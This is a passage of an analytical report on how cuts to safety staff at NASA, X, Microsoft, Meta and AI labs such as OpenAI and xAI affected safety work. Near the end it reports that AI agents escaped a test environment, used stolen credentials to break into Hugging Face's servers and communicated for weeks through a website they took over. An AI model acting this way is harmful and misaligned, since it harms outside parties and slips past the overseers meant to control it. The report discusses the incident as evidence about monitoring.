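Written records also make some staff losses less damaging. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The programme documented the reasons for every technical requirement, kept each director for at least eight years and rotated key staff through different jobs. A lab could record why it chose each test and which results had proved misleading. This would cost little, although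 notes can't capture everything an experienced evaluator knows.

### What inquiries can and cannot show

Inquiries are good at establishing the order of events. NASA's auditors showed that inspectors left, managers then found they still needed inspections, and inexperienced people ended up doing some of them. This sequence explains how a cut can cause a shortage, which a correlation between layoffs and profits cannot do.

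Inquiries can't show how often cuts do harm, because governments rarely investigate an employer that cut staff without incident. Suppose 100 employers cut their safety teams and 100 do not. Over the next ten years, four of the employers that made cuts have a serious accident, as do three of those that didn't. Someone who read only the inquiries into the four that made cuts would find staff cuts before every accident, even though the cuts added only one accident per 100 employers.

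This bias affects nearly every case above. British airports made national news because passengers missed their holidays, and CISA drew attention because it is politically controversial. Companies that cut a tenth of their safety engineers and never needed them again leave few public records. NASA's first round of cuts, which outside reviewers thought had done little harm, is a rare exception, and it is on record mainly because of what happened later.

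Hindsight also distorts investigations, because earlier warnings look much clearer once investigators know that a shuttle broke up. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate Challenger, compared launching a shuttle with known faults to playing Russian roulette. The Columbia board pointed out that this comparison makes sense only in hindsight, because NASA's staff had judged each launch separately and did not think they were gambling with lives.

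The NASA audits of 2000 are more reliable in this respect, because the auditors reported three years before the loss of Columbia and so could not have been influenced by it. But the auditors examined a programme that already showed signs of strain, so their findings don't indicate how common such shortages are.

The assessments that British nuclear operators write under condition 36 could provide a fairer sample. They are written before anyone knows how a change will turn out, so they should cover cuts that did no harm as well as cuts that caused trouble. If researchers could compare the predictions with the outcomes, they could begin to estimate how often managers misjudge a cut in safety staff.

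## Trust and safety cuts at technology platforms, 2022 to 2024

Social media companies employ trust and safety staff to find and remove harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material, threats, scams and hate speech. Software scores posts for how likely they are to break the rules. Human moderators, most of whom work for outside contractors, check the posts that the software or users have flagged. Engineers build and repair the software, and policy staff write the rules and deal with governments.

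A platform resembles a frontier lab more closely than a shuttle programme or an airport does. It is a software company, its safety staff bring in no revenue directly, and their workload doesn't shrink when sales fall. Several platforms also cut these staff during a downturn. In July 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and by September its shares had fallen by more than half that year.

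### Twitter's safety staff before and after the takeover

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, dismissed about half its staff on 4 November and renamed it X the following year. The best figures on its safety staff come from the company's answers to questions that eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required it to answer. eSafety published the answers in January 2024 and summarised them in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. The table compares staff numbers just before the takeover with those at the end of May 2023.

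| Staff worldwide | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The number of trust and safety engineers fell by around 80%, a figure The Washington Times (2024) wrongly gives for all trust and safety staff. The total number of moderators fell by just 13%, because nearly all of them worked for contractors.

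The loss of engineers may have done more damage than the drop in headcount suggests. Moderators can only check what reaches them, and X had far fewer people left to update the detection software when abusers changed their methods. A person familiar with X's safety work told Robison (2024), in *Inside the shifting plan at Elon Musk’s X*, that the number of moderators mattered less than clear policies and the tools for applying them, and that X had dismantled both.

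X's median response time to reports of hateful content also rose, by 20% for public posts and 75% for direct messages. This is the measurement most closely tied to staffing, although users may also have sent more reports.

The cuts continued after the first wave. In September 2023 X told the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, that it had 2,294 moderators. Fortune (2023) compares this with 16,974 at YouTube and 6,125 at TikTok, and notes that only 12 people on X's European moderation team spoke Arabic. X's next report showed almost 20% fewer moderators, covering seven EU languages instead of 11, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024). A 20% cut can therefore remove a skill entirely if only a few people had it, as in the critical areas at NASA that depended on one qualified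 person.

### Hiring again in Austin

X began planning a new moderation team in the spring of 2023, about six months after the mass layoffs. It wanted in-house specialists who knew a language and culture well enough to tell a joke from a threat, and it thought low-paid contract workers often could not do this. A former employee told Robison that the plan was to start with 75 people around San Francisco and grow to 500 if they did well.

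Musk preferred Austin, Texas, because it was cheaper. In January 2024, days before X's chief executive testified to the Senate about child safety, the company announced plans for a centre there with 100 full-time moderators. Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X vows 100-person content moderation office in Texas* (2024) reports that the team would focus on child sexual exploitation and help enforce other rules.

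By early February, LinkedIn profiles showed about a dozen recruits in Austin. Most seemed to have come from Accenture, a contractor that supplies moderators to technology companies. X was still advertising jobs there months later, and in September 2024 The Washington Times counted more than two dozen new openings in moderation and cybersecurity, most of them in Austin. The adverts don't show how many people X hired.

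The former employee estimated that recruiting and training a team of moderators would take three to five months if good applicants were available and nobody had to relocate. Julie Inman Grant, the head of eSafety, worked at Twitter from 2014 to 2016 and was in a legal dispute with X when she told Robison that the company's expertise had taken years to build. Her account is still compatible with the former employee's estimate, because a company can train someone to apply written rules in months but needs much longer to learn which rules and tools work against organised abuse.

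### What regulators penalised

X has received two well-known penalties since the cuts, and neither was for reducing its staff.

In February 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked Twitter what it was doing about child sexual abuse material, and it later fined the company A$610,500 over its answers to about 25 questions. X fought the fine, partly by arguing that Twitter had since merged into a new company, but admitted the breach in May 2026. Arab News' *Elon Musk's X loses Australia child protection compliance lawsuit* reports that the non-compliance lasted 38 days. The Federal Court ordered X to pay A$650,000, which the judge described as near the maximum, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*. Losing most of its policy staff could have made it harder for X to answer regulators, but the court penalised the incomplete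 answers, not the staff cuts.

The European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included failing to give researchers access to data. In July 2026, it accepted X's plan to fix the violations (BSS, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). The fine is still in dispute, and the US government has joined the effort to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

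The regulatory step that did concern staffing was milder. In May 2024 the Commission sent X a request for information, asking for internal documents about its shrinking moderation team, as part of a wider investigation opened the previous December. Such a request can lead to a fine only if the company answers wrongly or not at all.

Regulators could make such cuts expensive. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue for failing to deal with illegal content. But a company that expects weak enforcement will give the maximum fine little weight when deciding how many people to keep.

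### How much hate speech Twitter removed

If a safety team was achieving little before a cut, its loss will be hard to see in the results. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, collected all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022, five weeks before Musk took over Twitter. Native speakers of eight languages labelled a sample of 540,000. The researchers checked five months later which tweets were still online.

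About 80% of the hateful tweets stayed online. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and hateful tweets disappeared only slightly more often than harmless ones. The removal rate for scams was 29 percentage points higher than for neutral tweets, so Twitter could remove content in bulk when it made that a priority.

Most of those five months came after the takeover, so the result only partly reflects the old team's work. But the old team probably removed little hate speech too. Tonneau and colleagues cite an estimate from 2020, when Twitter was fully staffed, that only 3.6% of hateful tweets in English were gone a month after posting.

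In September 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported 300 hateful posts to X and found 86% still online a week later. This does not by itself show that moderation had collapsed, because the group's similar tests of several platforms, including Twitter, in 2021 and 2022 also found that the platforms had not acted on the large majority of reported posts.

### Hateful posts before and after the takeover

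Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, made the most thorough comparison over time. They sampled random five-minute periods from January 2022 to June 2023 and collected the English posts that contained slurs. They used Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is, to filter out posts that were probably not hateful. In a manual check of 100 posts that passed the filter, 91 were clearly harmful. For comparison, they sampled posts containing common words such as "thing". They estimated weekly totals by scaling up the counts from the sampled periods.

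| Estimated weekly average | Before the takeover | After the takeover | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | about +50% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

Hateful posts therefore increased much faster than activity on the platform as a whole. Transphobic posts rose most, by about 260%. Part of that increase came from a boycott of the beer brand Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender influencer, but leaving out the worst week reduced the overall rise in hateful posts only from 50% to 44%.

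The timing makes it hard to blame the layoffs for the rise in hate speech on Twitter. Hickey and colleagues found that hate speech was already rising just before Musk bought the company, perhaps because users expected looser rules. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) describes a count in which tweets containing hateful terms jumped from 84 an hour in the week before the takeover to 398 an hour just after midnight on 28 October. The mass layoffs came a week later, so they can't have caused that jump. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) found that hate speech among users who had posted hateful tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase.

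The staff cuts might still explain why the level stayed high until at least May 2023, but X also changed its rules during those months. It began making much hateful content less visible instead of removing it, let most suspended users back in, and in April 2023 dropped its protections against deliberately misgendering transgender people.

Data on account suspensions at X suggest that policy mattered more than the number of moderators. According to Stray, suspensions for hate speech fell 98%, from 104,565 in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024. X's moderation workforce shrank by far less, even counting the later cuts. If a company kept the same rules and cut a third of its moderators, suspensions would presumably fall, but not by 98%.

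### X's reply

X argues that hate speech should be measured by how many people see it, not by the number of hateful posts. In November 2022 Musk published a graph showing that views of hate speech were a third below their level before the takeover spike, but X never explained how it had defined or counted hate speech. In July 2023 the company said that posts it had labelled as hateful reached 81% fewer people than ordinary posts.

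The analytics company Sprinklr gave X some outside support. It used a list of about 300 slurs from Twitter and found that toxic posts in January and February 2023 received about a third as many views as other posts. Social Media Today reported that Sprinklr also judged 86% of posts containing the slurs to be inoffensive in context, so a simple count of slurs would greatly exaggerate the problem. That criticism applies less to the study by Hickey and colleagues, who filtered their posts and checked a sample by hand.

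Sprinklr compared toxic posts with other posts in the same two months, so its result can't show whether users saw less hate than before the cuts. The 70% rise in likes suggests they saw more, since likes tend to increase with views. Stray concludes that hateful posting rose, at least for a time, and that only X could establish whether people saw more of it.

The other defence of the cuts is that software can do much of the moderation. A former X insider told Robison that an AI system could judge posts with about 98% accuracy, while human moderators at any company managed about 65%. But accuracy can be misleading when the posts to be caught are rare. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets are hateful, so software that called every tweet harmless would be 99.7% accurate. Software that judged both hateful and harmless tweets correctly 98% of the time would flag about 284 of the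 290 hateful tweets in every 100,000, along with nearly 2,000 harmless ones. Only about one in eight flagged tweets would be hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues found the same problem in real systems, including GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. But the best conventional classifiers in each language ranked tweets well. About half of all hateful tweets were in the 3.2% with the highest scores, so human reviewers could concentrate on those. In a simulation of this approach, Twitter's reported staffing prevented only about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets. Enough reviewers to prevent 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Better software could therefore justify fewer reviewers per post, but X cut most of the engineers needed to build and maintain it.

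### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta closed much smaller teams, whose job was to anticipate harm from new products. These teams had more in common with a lab's safety researchers than X's moderators did.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. In October 2022 the company moved most of them to other teams, leaving about seven. A vice president told the team that senior executives were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. When staff objected, he said the team was "evolving", not going away. On 6 March 2023, Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs, as Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports.

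Microsoft said its Office of Responsible AI remained and that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in product teams. Former members replied that the office wrote principles, while their team had shown product designers how to apply them. Headcount can't settle this dispute, because hiring more people to write rules doesn't replace the work of applying them to products.

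The team had limited influence even before it closed. It had warned that Microsoft's image generator could copy living artists' styles and proposed blocking their names from requests. Employees told Platformer that the company launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

In September 2022, while cutting costs, Meta disbanded its responsible innovation team, a group of about two dozen people, including engineers and ethics specialists, who looked for potential harms in new products. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that most members were due to move to other roles, though Meta did not guarantee everyone a job. According to IT World Canada, the company said its resources would be better spent on teams dedicated to specific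 issues.

In November 2023 Meta also split up its responsible AI team. Most members went to the group developing generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its main products (Reuters, 2023). The reorganisation came during an AI boom, when Meta's revenue was growing again, so it was not a response to a downturn.

Zvika Krieger, who had led Meta's responsible innovation team, said that when money is short, such teams have to meet "a higher bar" for showing their impact (Vanham, Meyer and Murray, 2022, *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies, including Warby Parker*). He said Meta still had thousands of people working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation because nobody wants to use a platform full of toxic speech.

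If a frontier lab made the same choice in a downturn, it would keep the staff who stop its chatbot from offending customers, and perhaps the security engineers that business customers insist on. Researchers studying dangers from future models would be more likely to be cut, because their work has little effect on this year's sales.

### Savings, shortages and rebuilding

X's safety cuts probably saved money quickly, but not much. The 1,213 safety staff who left were a mixture of engineers and low-paid contractors. Assuming they cost an average of $100,000 a year each, the saving would be about $120 million a year. Twitter's revenue in 2021 was about $5 billion, most of it from advertising, and in July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. If the safety cuts caused even about a twentieth of that fall, the lost revenue would cancel out the saving. Nobody knows whether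 they did, because advertisers were also reacting to the new rules, the readmitted accounts and Musk's own posts.

The Microsoft and Meta teams were so small that closing them made no meaningful difference to either company's finances. Microsoft's team was down to about seven people, fewer than one in a thousand of the employees the company laid off.

X's experience also supports the claim that an employer can be left without people it still needs. Its responses slowed and it lost language coverage while the work continued, and within months it was planning a new team. But it did not try to restore what it had lost. The plan for Austin shrank from 500 people to 100, and the number of moderators elsewhere kept falling.

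The usual warning about layoffs assumes that the employer will eventually pay to replace the skills it lost. X could keep operating with less moderation because much of the harm fell on the people its users abused. An AI lab could likewise keep operating with fewer alignment researchers. It might never pay to replace them, so rehiring costs would be a poor guide to the damage.

None of these companies has published what it would have cost to rebuild its old team, so the cases provide little evidence on whether rebuilding costs more than keeping people. X's experience probably makes rebuilding look easier than it would be for an AI safety team. Contractors train moderators for many platforms, so X could recruit people who already knew the work. An alignment researcher needs years of technical training and then has to learn how a particular lab's models behave, and no contractor keeps thousands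 of such people available.

The change of owner also makes X an unusual case. Musk wanted fewer restrictions on speech as well as lower costs, and he might have cut the safety staff even if Twitter had been profitable. Meta's 2022 closure is closer to what a lab might do in a downturn, since the same management made the cut after revenue fell. It affected only about two dozen people, most of whom were expected to stay with the company, so it gives little idea of what would happen if a lab dismissed a large safety team.

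## Safety teams at AI labs, 2023 to 2026

Frontier labs have changed their safety teams repeatedly since 2023, and OpenAI has done so most often. Most of the people on the OpenAI teams that journalists often describe as "disbanded" or "lost" moved to other jobs in the company or resigned. As far as public reports show, none of the events in this table was a layoff.

| Date | Event at OpenAI | What happened to the people |
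|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | End of the Superalignment team | Both leaders resigned; the remaining members moved |
| October 2024 | End of the AGI Readiness team | The leader resigned; the others moved |
| January 2026 | Exit of a safety executive | Fired; the reason is disputed |
| February 2026 | End of the Mission Alignment team | All moved, including the leader |
| July 2026 | Merger of safety into research | The head of safety systems left; the teams got a new manager |
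| July 2026 | Change to the Preparedness team | The leader moved; whether the team still exists is disputed |
| October 2026 | Exit of three safety researchers | Fired; the reason is disputed |
| October 2026 | Exit of the author of OpenAI's safety reports | Resigned |

### OpenAI's teams up to early 2026

In 2023 OpenAI was adding safety teams. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), citing The Information, reports that the company gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three groups. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed the dangers of new models, and Superalignment looked for ways to align future AI more capable than people.

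OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when the two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike complained that safety had come second to products for years (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). The remaining members joined other research groups, and Leike went to Anthropic.

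Fortune later reported that OpenAI had never given Superalignment the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. If so, the team was losing capacity while it still had all its staff, and its headcount in early 2024 would not have shown the problem.

Resignations continued through the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. He said only about 16 remained in August. He suspected that many had left because, like him, they thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

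Kokotajlo's estimate implies that nearly half the group left within months, a far larger share than Trevor and Nyberg's figures would suggest even after a large layoff. A few departures change the percentage a lot in a group of 30, and the count comes from one critic. Still, it suggests that resignations alone can halve a safety team at a company that is growing and has dismissed nobody.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and the company moved the other members to other teams. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team's job as working out policies to help both the company and society. This work was advisory, so losing the team affected OpenAI's planning more than its testing of models.

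OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. The company confirmed that it had given every member another role (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" but left the company later that year.

In early January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT, though the news came out only in February. According to the radio station KFGO, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she called "absolutely false". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February over its advertising plans.

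### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke left after two years leading safety systems, and Saachi Jain became interim head. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes this as the second such merger in less than two years.

Leaders outside safety also left OpenAI. Business Insider counted 12 executive departures in 2026 by August, including the heads of applications and revenue. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year. With so many executives leaving, the safety exits can't all be evidence of a dispute over safety.

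The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to prevent them. According to the newspaper, OpenAI divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

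OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded its preparedness team, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI said it still had leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro had left the post of head of preparedness.

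The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Separate people now lead the work on biological and cyber risks, and Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, has moved to research on self-improving AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree on whether these specialists still work as one team. If they do, OpenAI only removed a layer of management; otherwise, it has kept their individual skills but may lose what they had learned about working together.

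OpenAI was not short of money when it made the change. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in August at about $40 billion, up more than 66% since the end of 2025.

### The firings and resignation of October 2026

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

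The researchers deny wrongdoing. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Korbak's account that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

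Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have a reasonable confidentiality rule and enforce it more strictly against its critics. OpenAI has not described what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't judge how serious any breach was.

Losing three people hardly changes the size of OpenAI's safety staff, but it could have a larger effect on their colleagues. The letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) warns that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and to work as they used to. If evaluators avoid contact with outside experts or soften their reports, the lab gets less value from its remaining staff.

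David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its main products, resigned at about the same time. He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, finding problems after release and then improving its safeguards, and that failures were growing as the models became more powerful. He wanted labs to have layers of backup, as nuclear plants do, so that a single mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's response that it was tightening security in its testing systems, monitoring its models better and working more with outside testers.

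Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought the rush from one launch to the next kept them from taking enough care. He did not mainly blame a lack of staff. More evaluators would help with the rushed work only if managers also gave them time to finish.

### OpenAI's hiring plan

These changes happened while OpenAI was planning to grow quickly. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI wanted to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) lists the main areas for hiring as product development, engineering, research and sales. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and its report doesn't show that OpenAI hired that many. But OpenAI expected to add about 3,500 people, so a lack of money was not why it was reorganising its safety teams.

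The plan does not specify how many of the new employees would work on safety. If a lab had 100 safety staff and kept them all while growing from 4,500 employees to 8,000, their share of the workforce would fall from 2.2% to 1.25%. They would also have more products and more of their colleagues' work to check, so the team could fall behind even if no one left.

Fast growth also means a smaller share of experienced staff. If OpenAI reached 8,000 employees, at least 44% of them would have joined during 2026. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026). When someone with that much experience leaves, few colleagues remember why the company adopted a particular test or safeguard.

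OpenAI was already narrowing its priorities while it was hiring. In March, Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, told staff that they could not miss their chance because of "side quests", according to Futurism. The company later closed its video app, Sora. A growing company can therefore put pressure on teams that don't bring in revenue, but it can offer their members other jobs. In a downturn it would have fewer jobs to offer, so the same decision could lead to layoffs.

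That pressure has increased since the summer. Some investors cut their commitments to OpenAI's latest funding round, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that executives told staff in early December to treat revenue growth as their "North Star". OpenAI has also put off its stock market listing until 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was because the company needed to be able to make safety decisions that were not obviously good for shareholders.

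### xAI and the Grok images

xAI, the lab Elon Musk founded in 2023, started with far fewer safety staff. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that only two or three people had worked on AI safety there for most of 2025. With a team that small, one resignation can remove a third or more of the staff.

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women and children to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature in January, after several governments threatened action or opened investigations.

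CNN reported that three safety staff had announced they were leaving in the weeks before the scandal. They included the head of product safety and the leader of a team that trained models to behave safely. This is the closest any lab has come to a public failure right after losing safety staff.

The departures still may not be why Grok produced the images. CNN also reported that Musk had long been unhappy about limits on what Grok could produce and had complained about restrictions on its image generator. As with hate speech on X, Musk set the staffing level and also wanted looser rules. A full safety team might have warned him about the images and been overruled.

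xAI made layoffs as well. It dismissed about 500 of the people who labelled its training data in September 2025, and in February 2026 Musk said a reorganisation had required "parting ways with some people". Public reports don't show how many of the second group worked on safety, if any. The company had raised $20 billion the month before, so it was not about to run out of cash.

### Meta and smaller AI companies

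Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in its AI division in October 2025. The layoffs affected its long-standing research laboratory and its product and infrastructure teams, but spared the new group building its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Meta encouraged those affected to apply for other jobs in the company.

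Meta's revenue was growing by about a quarter a year at the time, so it made these cuts to reorganise, not in response to a downturn. It kept the small group it considered most important for future models and cut other staff. A lab that made the same choice in a downturn would keep safety staff only if it thought its best models depended on them.

Meta also laid off employees who checked new products for privacy and other risks, because it was automating much of their work. It said experts would still review new and complicated cases. This plan depends on keeping enough experienced reviewers to notice when the software gets a case wrong.

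Better examples of financial pressure come from smaller companies. Stability AI, the British developer of an image generator, ran short of money and laid off about a tenth of its staff in April 2024. Scale AI, which prepares training data and evaluates models, laid off about 200 employees, or 14%, in July 2025. It was losing money, and large customers had reduced their business with it after Meta bought almost half of the company.

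These two AI companies laid off staff under financial pressure, but nobody has published how many safety staff either one dismissed or what it later spent to replace them. Neither company was developing the most capable general-purpose models. The layoffs are evidence that AI developers, like other employers, cut staff when money runs short, but they are evidence of little else.

### Growth at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

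Other labs have expanded their safety teams. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in about 20 months. These figures exclude other AI safety staff at Google, and the company does not regularly publish such numbers.

Anthropic doesn't regularly publish a count of its safety staff either. It has hired well-known people from OpenAI, including Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who had led alignment work. But OpenAI recruited Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* covers a resignation at Anthropic in the same week as Hitzig's at OpenAI.

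When a researcher moves from one lab to another, the field keeps that person's general skills. OpenAI's losses therefore overstate the loss to society, just as German universities' losses after 1933 would overstate the loss to science. But the new employer can't use everything the researcher knew about the old employer's unreleased models, and the old employer may have nobody else who knows it.

Growth at these labs is also weak evidence of how they would treat safety staff in a downturn, because both have had plenty of money. Anthropic might protect its safety staff in a bad year, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and many customers choose it for its reputation, but that remains a guess until its revenue or funding falls.

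### Separate safety teams or safety staff in every team

OpenAI says its reorganisations make safety work more effective. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in July that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the later changes as bringing research, safety, security and model development closer together.

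There is a good argument for placing safety researchers in the training team. Suppose a separate team first tests a model two weeks before its planned release and finds that it helps with hacking. Fixing the problem might mean repeating months of training, so managers will be tempted to add a quick filter instead. A safety researcher who had been in the training team from the beginning could have noticed the ability developing and changed the training then. Engineers can also file away a central team's reports without acting on them.

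Critics worry that a safety researcher who reports to the manager responsible for a release has less power to delay it. The Columbia investigators made a similar criticism of NASA, whose safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. Splitting up safety work can also leave nobody responsible for risks that span several fields. For example, a model with only moderate skill in biology and hacking might be able to steal a laboratory's data and then use it.

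Evidence since the July merger is mixed but partly supports OpenAI. In early August the company slowed work on its next model after finding that its hacking abilities had reached the level OpenAI calls critical. Around the start of October it shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests. So people at OpenAI could still stop a release after safety staff had moved under a research executive. The company has not said who made the August decision, and two examples can't show whether it missed other dangers.

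As a compromise, safety researchers could work within product teams day to day while a separate manager sets their pay, judges their performance and can delay a release. This takes more management time, and the researchers may still come to see problems as their product colleagues do. But it would solve the problem of late testing without making the researchers report to the people whose work they test.

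Whether a lab keeps its safety staff in one team or spreads them across product groups would affect what happened in a downturn. A separate team is easy to find in a budget, so executives can close it with one decision, as Microsoft did with its ethics and society team. Safety staff in 20 product groups are harder to remove all at once. But if each group has to cut a tenth of its people, 20 managers may each decide they can do without their safety researcher, and nobody will see how many the lab has lost in total. A lab that spreads out its safety staff therefore needs a central list of who they are and what only they can do.

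### Whether missing staff have caused an incident

Investigators have not publicly traced any AI incident to a safety job that a lab cut or left empty. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has prompted the most suspicion of such a link. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen passwords or keys to enter the platform's servers, looking for information they needed for a task.

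The reported end of the Preparedness team can't have caused the break-in, which happened first. The merger of safety into research is also an unlikely cause, since The Next Web reports that the agents' activity ran for months before anyone caught it. Earlier staff losses are harder to rule out, because researchers who left in 2024 might have built better monitoring if they had stayed, though nobody can show that they would have.

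Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar behaviour by their own models. Anthropic has no comparable history of dissolving safety teams, which makes missing safety staff a less convincing explanation. The labs may all have underestimated what their agents could do, or connected tests to the internet without enough care.

A senator's letter to OpenAI, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), called the break-in a failure of both safeguards and containment. The letter describes agents that took over a website and used it to communicate for weeks. That points to weak monitoring, which is partly a staffing problem. But a lab can have too few people watching its agents because it never hired enough, and the incident would be evidence about the harm from cutting staff only if the lab had let them go.

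Labs seldom release the details an investigator would need to establish that a staff cut caused an incident. The clearest evidence would be a warning that nobody read because the person who used to read such warnings had left, or a test that the lab stopped running when a team closed. NASA's auditors found evidence of this kind when inexperienced workers took over wiring inspections. METR has had unusual access to OpenAI's records on the break-in, so a similar inquiry is possible in principle. Evaluators would need staffing records as well as technical ones.

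### What laws and company policies require

No American or European rule sets a minimum number of safety staff at an AI lab. The closest is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it promise that top management will make sure the people responsible for managing severe risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. They also promise to give the people who assess those risks enough independence, and not to retaliate against employees who report concerns to the authorities.

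OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the limit would be $1.2 billion.

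The word "appropriate" is the weak point. A lab that halved its evaluation team could argue that software now did much of the testing, and the Commission would have to show that the remaining staff were too few for the risks. The Commission could still ask who had taken over each task, which a lab would find hard to answer if it had made the cuts without planning for them.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and make sure staff carry it out. Developers must follow their framework, and if they change it substantially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require any particular level of staffing or spending.

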